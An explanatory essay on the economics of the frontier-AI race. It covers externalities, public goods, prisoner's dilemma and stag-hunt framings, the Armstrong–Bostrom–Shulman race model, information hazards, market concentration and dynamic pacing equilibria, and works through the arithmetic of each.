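# Incentives, externalities and collective action in AI development

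## Why sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they compete hard, much of it over speed. Several of their leaders say that the technology could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Most heads of the leading Western labs signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

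Clever, well-informed people can help to bring about something they fear because they face a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Some may instead be insincere or wrong about the danger, but a collective-action problem can arise without bad faith or stupidity. Economists worked out the ideas behind this explanation for factories, pastures and trade unions long before anyone applied them to AI.

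### Who pays and who benefits

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and does not show up in what the actor pays or earns. The British economist Arthur Pigou built much of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) on the gap between an activity's return to the person who carries it out and its return to society. Suppose a developer sells a voice-cloning model, and a swindler uses it to imitate a pensioner's grandson and persuade her to wire money. The developer earns the subscription revenue, while the pensioner bears the loss. Unless something makes the developer internalise that loss, meaning bear it and so take it into account, the developer will spend too little on preventing it.

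Much of the benefit of safety spending goes to people who didn't pay for it. A public good is something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the term to protection against AI disasters, since the precautions a company pays for benefit everyone, including its rivals. This encourages free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or spending without contributing. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups with a shared interest, especially large ones, often fail to act on it. He allowed an exception for what he called a privileged group, in which some member gains enough from the good to supply it alone.

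Whether a single actor would provide AI safety alone depends on which part of safety one means. The research group AI Impacts (2016) sorted global public goods by whose effort they depend on. For asteroid defence, one actor's best effort is enough, and one rich country may well find it worth the money. Nuclear non-proliferation requires mutual restraint among countries. A published technique for catching a deceptive model looks like asteroid defence, because one lab can supply it to the whole world. Pacing, which means holding development below full speed so that safety work can keep up, looks much more like non-proliferation.

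Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), considered what happens when people harmed by an externality can bargain with whoever causes it. If everyone's legal rights were clear and nothing hindered bargaining, the parties would reach the deal that left them jointly best off. Real bargains have transaction costs, because people must find one another, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps them. These costs are high in AI. Three developers could negotiate with one another, but each would struggle to verify what the others were training, and the billions of people who share the risk, including those not yet born, cannot take part.

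Institutions can reduce such costs. The economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as a society's rules, from statutes to unwritten customs, which shape people's incentives. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herdsmen who share a pasture will ruin it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts, each keeps all the income from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage. Elinor Ostrom found fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had avoided such ruin for generations by making and enforcing their own rules. A counterpart in AI would be a rule among developers to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, with a penalty for breaking it.

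### Three firms and a shared risk

Suppose three developers each have a stake worth 100. Any of them can speed up, which earns that firm 6 and adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which all three lose everything.

A firm that speeds up alone gains 6 and has an expected loss of 4 (4 percent of 100), for a net gain of 2, while each rival has an expected loss of 4. The rivals have the same incentive to speed up. If all three do, the added risk is 12 points and each firm ends at 6 − 12, or −6. (The exact figure is a little worse, since a catastrophe would also wipe out the extra 6.) A firm that holds back while the other two speed up gives up the gain of 6 to avoid only its own 4 points of risk, and ends at −8.

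Whatever the others do, a firm ends up 2 better off by speeding up than by holding back. But when all three speed up, each ends up 6 worse off than if none had. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Warning the firms about the dangers of AI would not change their choices, because they have already calculated the payoffs correctly.

The catastrophe would also harm people outside the firms. If it would cost them 10,000, each firm that speeds up imposes an expected loss of 400 on them, which no firm counts. The firms would not necessarily count that loss even if they made an agreement with each other. If speeding up earned each firm 15 instead of 6, each would gain 3 when all three raced (15 − 12), so they would agree to race, and the public would bear an expected loss of 1,200.

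Some recent economic models of the race omit these outside losses. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that, partly for this reason, the best speed for the labs jointly is not the best speed for society. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a disaster costs firms only their profits, and note that firms that counted any of society's losses would find it easier to sustain a slower pace.

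### Taking from rivals and endangering them

The 6 in the example might come from customers who get something useful sooner. It might also come at rivals' expense, because the firm that arrives first takes a prize, such as market leadership, that one of them would otherwise have won. The contest effect is the incentive to speed up in order to take a prize from rivals. The hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk created by one firm's speed that falls on others. People who talk about "racing", meaning developing as fast as possible because rivals might otherwise arrive first, tend to conflate the two.

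Suppose a firm's whole gain of 6 from speeding up is prize taken from its two rivals, 3 from each. A firm that speeds up alone still nets 2. If all three speed up, though, the amounts they take from each other cancel out, and each firm ends at −12 instead of −6, twice the earlier loss. A firm that holds out while both rivals speed up ends at −14, so it still does 2 better by joining in, the same incentive as before.

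In this version, removing either force would stop the race. If a firm had to bear its rivals' expected losses as well as its own, it would compare a loss of 12 with a gain of 6 and hold back. If the prize no longer depended on who came first, racing would not bring the gain of 6, and the firm would hold back to avoid its own expected loss of 4.

With other numbers one force can keep some racing going by itself. Gan separates them in a model with N labs, by asking how much a further month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before anyone accepts it. Labs acting together accept the month if the reduction is at least r, the monthly discount rate, which is the plain cost of waiting. A lab acting alone holds out for

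Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning it. The excess over r has two parts. One is (N − 1)r, the hazard externality: the lab counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds, yet enjoys the full benefit of arriving sooner. The other is κ(N − 1)π, the contest effect, and in Gan's calibration it is much the larger. The two also feed each other, since a lab that ignores most of the danger gives more relative weight to every gain from speed, the prize included. A common rule, meaning a limit or standard that binds every competing firm at once, deals with both, because nobody gets ahead under it and the choice of speed takes in the hazard to all the labs.

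### When assurance is enough

The three-firm example is a prisoner's dilemma. In the original, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the game by how a player's four payoffs rank, from best to worst: defecting while the other cooperates (the "temptation"), mutual cooperation (the "reward"), mutual defection (the "punishment"), and cooperating while the other defects (the "sucker" payoff). Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so a player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose. An AI firm in this position would speed up even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back.

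W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes two other games. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and either can leave to catch a rabbit. Both would most like to share the stag, so each will stay if he trusts the other to stay, and will go after the rabbit if he doesn't. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each would most like to keep going while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash.

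The same three firms can face any of these games, depending on how much danger each successive firm adds, even if the gain stays at 6 and the total danger stays at 12 percentage points.

| Points of risk added by the first, second and third firm to speed up | No rival speeds up | One rival speeds up | Both rivals speed up | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | hold back 0, speed up +2 | hold back −4, speed up −2 | hold back −8, speed up −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
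| 10, 1, 1 | hold back 0, speed up −4 | hold back −10, speed up −5 | hold back −11, speed up −6 | Stag hunt |
| 1, 1, 10 | hold back 0, speed up +5 | hold back −1, speed up +4 | hold back −2, speed up −6 | Chicken |

When each firm adds 4 points, promises fail, and only a penalty or reward worth more than 2 changes the choice. When the first firm to go ahead does most of the damage, no firm wants to be first, and good evidence that the others are holding back will keep every firm holding back. When the world becomes dangerous only once the last firm goes ahead, every firm wants to be one of the two that go while the third holds back. Trust then does harm, because a firm that is confident a rival will hold back has a reason to speed up. A commitment device, which is an arrangement that makes it costly or impossible to go back on a promise, also does harm if a firm uses it to bind itself to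 going ahead.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same arithmetic holds for any two equal rivals. The first to build AGI, an AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks, gets A and the other gets B. Each has an even chance of being first unless only one hurries, in which case the slower one's chance falls to x. If either hurries, both lose c. A country that hurries while its rival is patient therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller.

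If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, a country gains 12 by hurrying, before counting the shared loss. A shared loss of 8 creates a prisoner's dilemma, and one of 20 creates a stag hunt. Even in the stag hunt, a promise to wait may not be enough on its own. Hurrying leaves a country 8 worse off if its rival waits, but 12 better off if its rival is already hurrying, because both will then suffer the loss of 20 anyway. A country should therefore wait only if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will too, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

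*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds a similar threshold in the probability of catastrophe. If the winner gains W at the loser's expense and a catastrophe does harm D, mutual restraint becomes stable once that probability passes W/(W + D). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. A commenter objected that victory could be worth a great deal to a leader who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age. If he values victory as much as he dreads catastrophe, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

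Some writers think the danger makes racing a mistake even for the racer. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, model a race between states for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that its upside may be smaller than people suppose. Katja Grace, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), thinks going fast is not clearly good even for the selfish. These arguments apply only partly to companies, because a company's loss, c, cannot exceed what the company is worth, and a company that falls behind may go under.

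People who see little danger may not face a dilemma. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1, an ordering that game theorists call Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only because risk builds up over the whole race. Two careful players can expect 59 in total, while two reckless ones can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so recklessness leaves both worse off once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. A speed limit looks like a pure loss to anyone who puts the risk well below such a threshold.

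### What keeps other products safe

De Neufville and Baum (2021) reviewed the research on these problems in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*. Their main distinction is between cases where private and collective interests converge, as when companies settle on a common platform, and cases where they diverge, as in an adversarial race. In their view, a race may bring useful systems sooner, but it becomes dangerous when the interest in speed conflicts with the interest in safety. De Neufville adds that interests are easiest to align when suppliers can restrict a good to those who pay for it and its supply is unlimited. Protection from a global disaster cannot be restricted in this way. They identify three types of remedy (government regulation, private markets and self-organisation) and do not expect any one of them to cover every case.

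Market pressure, liability law and regulation work tolerably well in other industries. Drug companies, for example, also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't normally race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, attributes this difference to established industries bearing more of the cost of their failures. Customers who can judge safety pay less for a dangerous product, courts make its maker compensate the injured, and regulators forbid or fine the worst conduct. Together these pressures limit how far competition can reduce safety.

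Market pressure, liability law and regulation may each do less to make AI safe than they do for other products. Customers can't inspect a neural network, just as passengers can't inspect flight software, and learning from accidents is a poor method when an accident may be irreversible. Developers may not understand their systems either, and an overconfident developer will invest too little in safety even when acting in good faith. Lawsuits work badly when the harm is diffuse, like a general loss of trust in online sources, or when it exceeds what any company or insurer could pay. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country. If progress came suddenly, a firm could also gain a large lead before customers or courts had time to react. Askell and colleagues wrote when little law addressed AI specifically. More does now, most visibly the European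 Union's AI Act of 2024, but regulators still need a way to judge how dangerous a given model is.

They concede that the argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that this often outweighs a head start. They also warn against trying to fix every collective-action problem. A price war hurts all the sellers but benefits their customers, and competition law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it. The cooperation they propose covers safety spending and leaves companies free to compete on research.

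What would make such cooperation likely? In their account a company develops responsibly if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Here p is a company's confidence that the other company will cooperate, and a is what it gets if both do. It gets b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Each of the five factors changes one of these values. High trust raises p, and shared upside raises a, for instance when customers pay more for safe products. Low exposure raises b, so a company loses less if it is cautious and the other is not. Low advantage reduces c, for instance through a fine for cutting corners, and shared downside reduces d. When two front-runners are close together, c rises because a small saving on safety may decide who leads.

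Trust does not change the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer does better by defecting whatever the probability p that its rival cooperates. In chicken, trusting a rival to cooperate makes defecting more attractive. Askell and colleagues note that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Someone unsure which of those two games developers are playing therefore has a reason to prefer penalties to assurances alone. The inequality also represents responsibility as a yes-or-no choice, but companies decide how much to spend on safety, sometimes fall short unintentionally, and often cannot tell whether a rival has kept its word.

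## Models in which firms choose between speed and safety once

In the simplest formal models of the AI race, each firm chooses once how cautious to be, without seeing what the others choose, and then one of them wins. Real companies watch each other and adjust, which takes a more complicated model to capture. But a model with a single choice is enough to calculate how the danger changes with the number of competitors, how much each of them minds losing and, less obviously, how much they know about one another.

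### A race with one winner

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses its level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of precautions and the losers' levels have no effect.

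A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For a company, e is how much it loses by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model to study firms that share the prize, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster: being first may bring only a modest advantage, and a disaster could damage the wider economy.

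The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. When μ is close to 0, only risk-taking can put a team ahead, and in equilibrium the teams take no precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of e·s, so the trim gains it ε·e·s/μ. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Precautions stop falling when the gain equals the cost, at

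s = μ/(e·n),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and so will seldom suffer from its own carelessness, while each corner it cuts still improves its odds by the same amount.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), so more capable teams choose more safety. The probability of disaster is then 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], as long as μ is below en − e + 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second most capable team. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by reducing its own safety further. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], as long as μ is below e. When μ is above these limits, some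 winners are completely safe and the formulas change.

With μ at 1.5, the full formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The teams gain nothing from the risk they take in the first column. Two teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of 0.75 and win half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.375. If both took complete precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. A common rule would have no downside for them, because in this model the only drawback of safety is the risk of losing the race.

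Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take chances with safety, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. This happens only when skill matters far more than cutting corners, and even then Armstrong and colleagues would split up teams only in very specific situations. They generally advise encouraging groups to merge.

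### Knowing where the rivals stand

Surprisingly, the table shows that knowledge does harm. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a truth that causes harm when it spreads. A government that required AI companies to publish how capable their systems were might therefore make the race worse.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the original model, the team with the tiniest edge in score wins for certain. An early draft of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), sets out the alternative. If two teams have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

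exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

where m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20. The original model is the limit in which m is infinite.

News about capabilities can now raise or lower the risk. Two teams that learn they are close will both cut corners, because a small gain in speed may decide the race, while two that learn they are far apart will take more care, because cutting corners would hardly change the outcome. When each team knows only its own capability, neither learns that the race is nearly decided, so weak teams keep cutting corners. In the draft's main simulation, with two teams and enmity at 0.9, publishing everyone's capability raises the risk only when m is above about 6 and lowers it below that. Complete ignorance, in which teams don't know even their own capability, is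 never the more dangerous condition in either version of the model, but companies can't choose to be ignorant of what they have built.

Whether disclosure would make a race between AI companies less dangerous therefore depends on where progress comes from. If it comes mostly from applying more computing power to known methods, m is likely to be high, because the company with the most computing power leads the race. If progress depends on finding a new algorithm, luck matters more and m is lower. Disclosure is most dangerous when progress comes mostly from computing power and the companies are almost level.

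Competitors can also keep taking risks after learning that a rival is less of a threat. Emery and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which pressed ahead partly because the Americans didn't know how close Germany was to building a bomb. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A lab that comes second may have a powerful and badly controlled system, especially if progress is gradual and the losers are close behind. The draft therefore treats overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's precautions and the losers'. This raises the risk because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team can now free ride on the others' precautions. In the 25 percent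 case in the table, giving the loser's precautions the same weight as the winner's halves the safety level each team chooses, from 0.75 to 0.375, and raises the probability of disaster to 62.5 percent.

Publishing research findings, unlike publishing capabilities, lets other labs catch up. In Gan's model, each lab chooses once what share of its computing power goes to capability research. If labs publish every capability finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier. None can get ahead, and each bears all the danger its own research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals.

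### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds budgets and dates, which *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival. This risk is the probability of doom given that AGI arrives.

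The first result is that when the same total stock of chips and researchers is spread over more firms, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and the conditional risk is higher. The incentive resembles the one in the formula μ/(e·n). A firm benefits from its own safety work only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. On this account, breaking up a large AI company would make the industry more dangerous even if the breakup added no money or computing power.

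They also identify a critical market size above which the expected payoff of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, because the risk of catastrophe outweighs the prize. Firms keep racing even then. An example with invented numbers shows how the payoff can turn negative. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent with three firms in the race and 35 percent with four. The expected payoff of achieving AGI is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 with three firms and 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 200 = −5 with four.

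A firm with no rivals would not build a technology worth −5 to it, but a firm competing with three others would. If it drops out, the other three carry on, and it still has a 30 percent chance of losing 200, for an expected loss of 60. If it stays in, it has a one-in-four chance of gaining 65 and faces an expected loss of 70, for a net expected loss of about 54. It does better by staying, although all four would be better off with 0 if they all stopped. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

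*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a method borrowed from the pricing of investment options. It calls the zone in which firms invest at a loss the "suicide region". Dziuda and her co-authors think their own model helps explain why some heads of AI companies publicly warn about the technology while spending billions to build it.

The arithmetic holds only if a firm has a great deal to lose. Since a company cannot lose more than it is worth, the prize might be positive for the company but negative for its chief executive, who also counts his own life and his family's among the possible losses.

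### What would slow such a race

Because fragmentation raises the risk, consolidation can lower it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation improves welfare in some environments, and Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. Merging AI companies would slow the race but lose some of those benefits. It would also put more power in fewer hands, which a calculation about speed and doom doesn't include.

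In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the conditional risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because the firms put enough of the increase into safety. With many firms, the conditional risk rises. A plausible reason is that a firm with something to gain from success will invest in protecting it, while one that races only because the others do has less to protect. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the conditional risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. But that support would also bring AGI sooner, leaving governments and outside researchers less time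 to prepare.

A firm's credible promise to go slowly can also help, because in the model its competitors slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. The payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* suggest why. If two teams have enmity of 0.5 and safety levels of 0.6, winning is worth 0.6 and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so winning adds 0.3. If one team commits to complete safety, losing to it is worth 0.5, so winning adds only 0.1. The other team then has less reason to reduce its own safety in order to win. When enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing however careful the winner is, so this effect disappears, although a slower rival is still easier to beat without taking risks.

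Gan's model suggests that one firm's promise to slow down would achieve less than a common rule. In his main scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and the industry gets only part of the benefit. With a different prize structure, the rivals' response might not reinforce its restraint at all. These figures describe an assumed scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 18 months and the 75 percent, for instance, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The gap between one firm's restraint and a common rule depends less on those inputs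 than on the fact that the other labs still have a prize to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a publicly supported AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. Adding a competitor usually makes things worse, so the benefit depends on the project staying cautious. It helps directly if it wins, and it can also make private firms more careful because, as with the committed rival, they have less reason to fear losing to a safe winner. If the government later decided it had to beat another country, that benefit would disappear, leaving one more competitor in the race.

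Companies in this position have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris account that a firm may welcome limits on the whole industry because they ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. An industry's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or a trick to keep competitors out.

### How much rests on the assumptions

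The often-repeated claim that more firms mean more danger doesn't hold in every model. Polborn (2025) reached the opposite result in *Competitively Irresponsible*, a year before he co-wrote the paper on critical market size. In the 2025 model, all players choose the same level of risky activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces the recklessness. Gan finds that each lab races harder as labs are added, provided the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Going from one competitor to two is dangerous in all of these models, but the effect of going from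 three to six varies between them.

All of these models depend on a prize that goes mainly to whoever is first. If customers spread their business over several suppliers, enmity (e) is small and the risk is lower. In the table, halving enmity cuts the risk from 50 to 33 percent for two teams that know only their own capability. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can even make firms too slow, compared with what would maximise their joint profit. A first-mover advantage can lead them to deploy AI too early, especially when their systems are similar, but a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to itself, and then too few firms enter. A large prize may also reduce the number of competitors. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models the race as a contest in which everyone pays for research and one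 team takes the whole prize, and finds that only the most competitive teams take part. It also finds that an intermediate prize, won on the way to AGI, affects how much effort goes into the quality of the research. AI companies already earn large revenues from systems that fall short of AGI, so a model with a single prize at the end leaves out much of what they are competing for.

The result about fragmentation also assumes that the industry's resources are fixed. That is reasonable over a few months, when the supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers is limited. Over several years, firms can raise capital and build data centres, and a new entrant may bring in money that would otherwise have gone outside the industry. Adding a firm then also adds resources, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat as a separate change with its own effect. Applying their model to a proposed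 merger would therefore require knowing whether investors would give the merged firm as much as they would have given the separate firms.

The results of these models depend most on the assumption that firms must trade safety against speed. This is true of some precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Other precautions make a product better. A model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't delete a customer's files is both safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is generally hard to separate from spending on quality, and concludes that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident.

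Armstrong and colleagues' model can be changed slightly to include the sales a team gains by being safe. Suppose customers make up for a fraction b of the ground a team loses through its precautions, so that its score is c − (1 − b)s. When nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium level of safety becomes μ/[(1 − b)·e·n]. If μ is 1.5 and enmity e is 1, two teams reach complete safety once b is 25 percent, but five teams need 70 percent. A modest commercial reward for safety that is enough with few competitors can therefore fall well short with many.

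Customers will pay only for safety they can notice. The same study of insurance argues that frontier companies invest heavily in making their products dependable but neglect the forward-looking research needed to prevent rare catastrophes, because the race for market share keeps them focused on short-term results. Such research has a b close to 0. A firm with a fixed safety budget may even shift money from this research to fixing the failures that customers complain about, which makes the product more reliable but a catastrophe more likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's long-standing hope of a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, but he now thinks that fully addressing the risks also requires companies to slow the improvement of their models.

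## Models in which firms watch and respond to each other over time

A company that can watch its rivals can slow down now and speed up again if nobody follows, which it couldn't do if it had to make a single, final choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia work out when this ability is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without government intervention.

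### A safety threshold that moves

Each firm in their model chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually outrun it. If D is the distance by which the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold, disaster strikes at the rate

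λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0.

Here λ₀ is a jump in risk at the threshold, which may be zero, and φ(D) is a further risk that starts at zero and never falls as the distance D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Since the risk depends on the leader's position and not its speed, a firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up.

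A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions. If two firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g, with no risk. If they are already somewhat above it, both pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, both race, because the lost growth and the danger while waiting would be too great. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. The leader lets it catch up at once, races for a while first, or races forever, whichever benefits the leader most.

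Which of these strategies is an equilibrium depends on what the paper calls the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold as bad for the firms as the actual risk, which may rise over time. The last column of the table uses invented numbers. A year at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 30 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20 percent, and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm.

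| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Example, hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 5% |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 5% to 15% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 15% |

When two firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g, which adds (1 − g)(α − β) to its profit growth. If the hazard is lower than this amount, both firms prefer racing to pacing. Neither could then make the other slow down, because a firm that races from the threshold earns at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does.

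The upper limit concerns a leader whose rival will never slow down. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Above the upper limit, this brief period of safety is worth the shrinking lead, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the limits, both firms may race even though both would prefer to pace. With a hazard of 10 percent a year and a discount rate of 12 percent, each firm is worth 14.3 years of current profit if both pace and 8.3 if both race. But a firm that slows down alone only falls behind. The gap between the limits is (1 − g)β, so it disappears if one firm's progress doesn't harm the other.

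Whether firms pause also depends on timing. With the same numbers, two evenly matched firms will pause if the threshold can reach them within about 4.3 years and race if it would take longer. An industry that starts to consider restraint late may therefore have members who no longer want it, even though the danger has grown.

So far the firms have reacted only to the current situation. If they can also react to the past, each can pace while threatening to race forever if anyone ever stops pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the lower limit in the table does not change. Reacting to the past also allows riskier forms of cooperation. In part of the middle range, including the example above, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. An arrangement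 that suits both firms is therefore not necessarily safe, even without counting the harm to outsiders.

### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster progress on safety has two opposite effects on the incentive to race. It makes racing less dangerous, because the leader gets ahead of the threshold more slowly, but it also reduces what a firm can gain by racing, because firms that keep pace with the threshold move faster too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the second effect is stronger. If safety advanced at 80 percent of racing speed instead of 50 percent, the limits in the example would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent, and a hazard of 10 percent a year would be enough to rule out perpetual racing. Safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain as well as making systems safer.

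Safety research may not end the race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, racing forever can remain an equilibrium.

Patience favours pacing because a race is most dangerous near its end, when the leader is far above the threshold. A firm that discounts the future heavily gives those years little weight. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience does not affect the limits.

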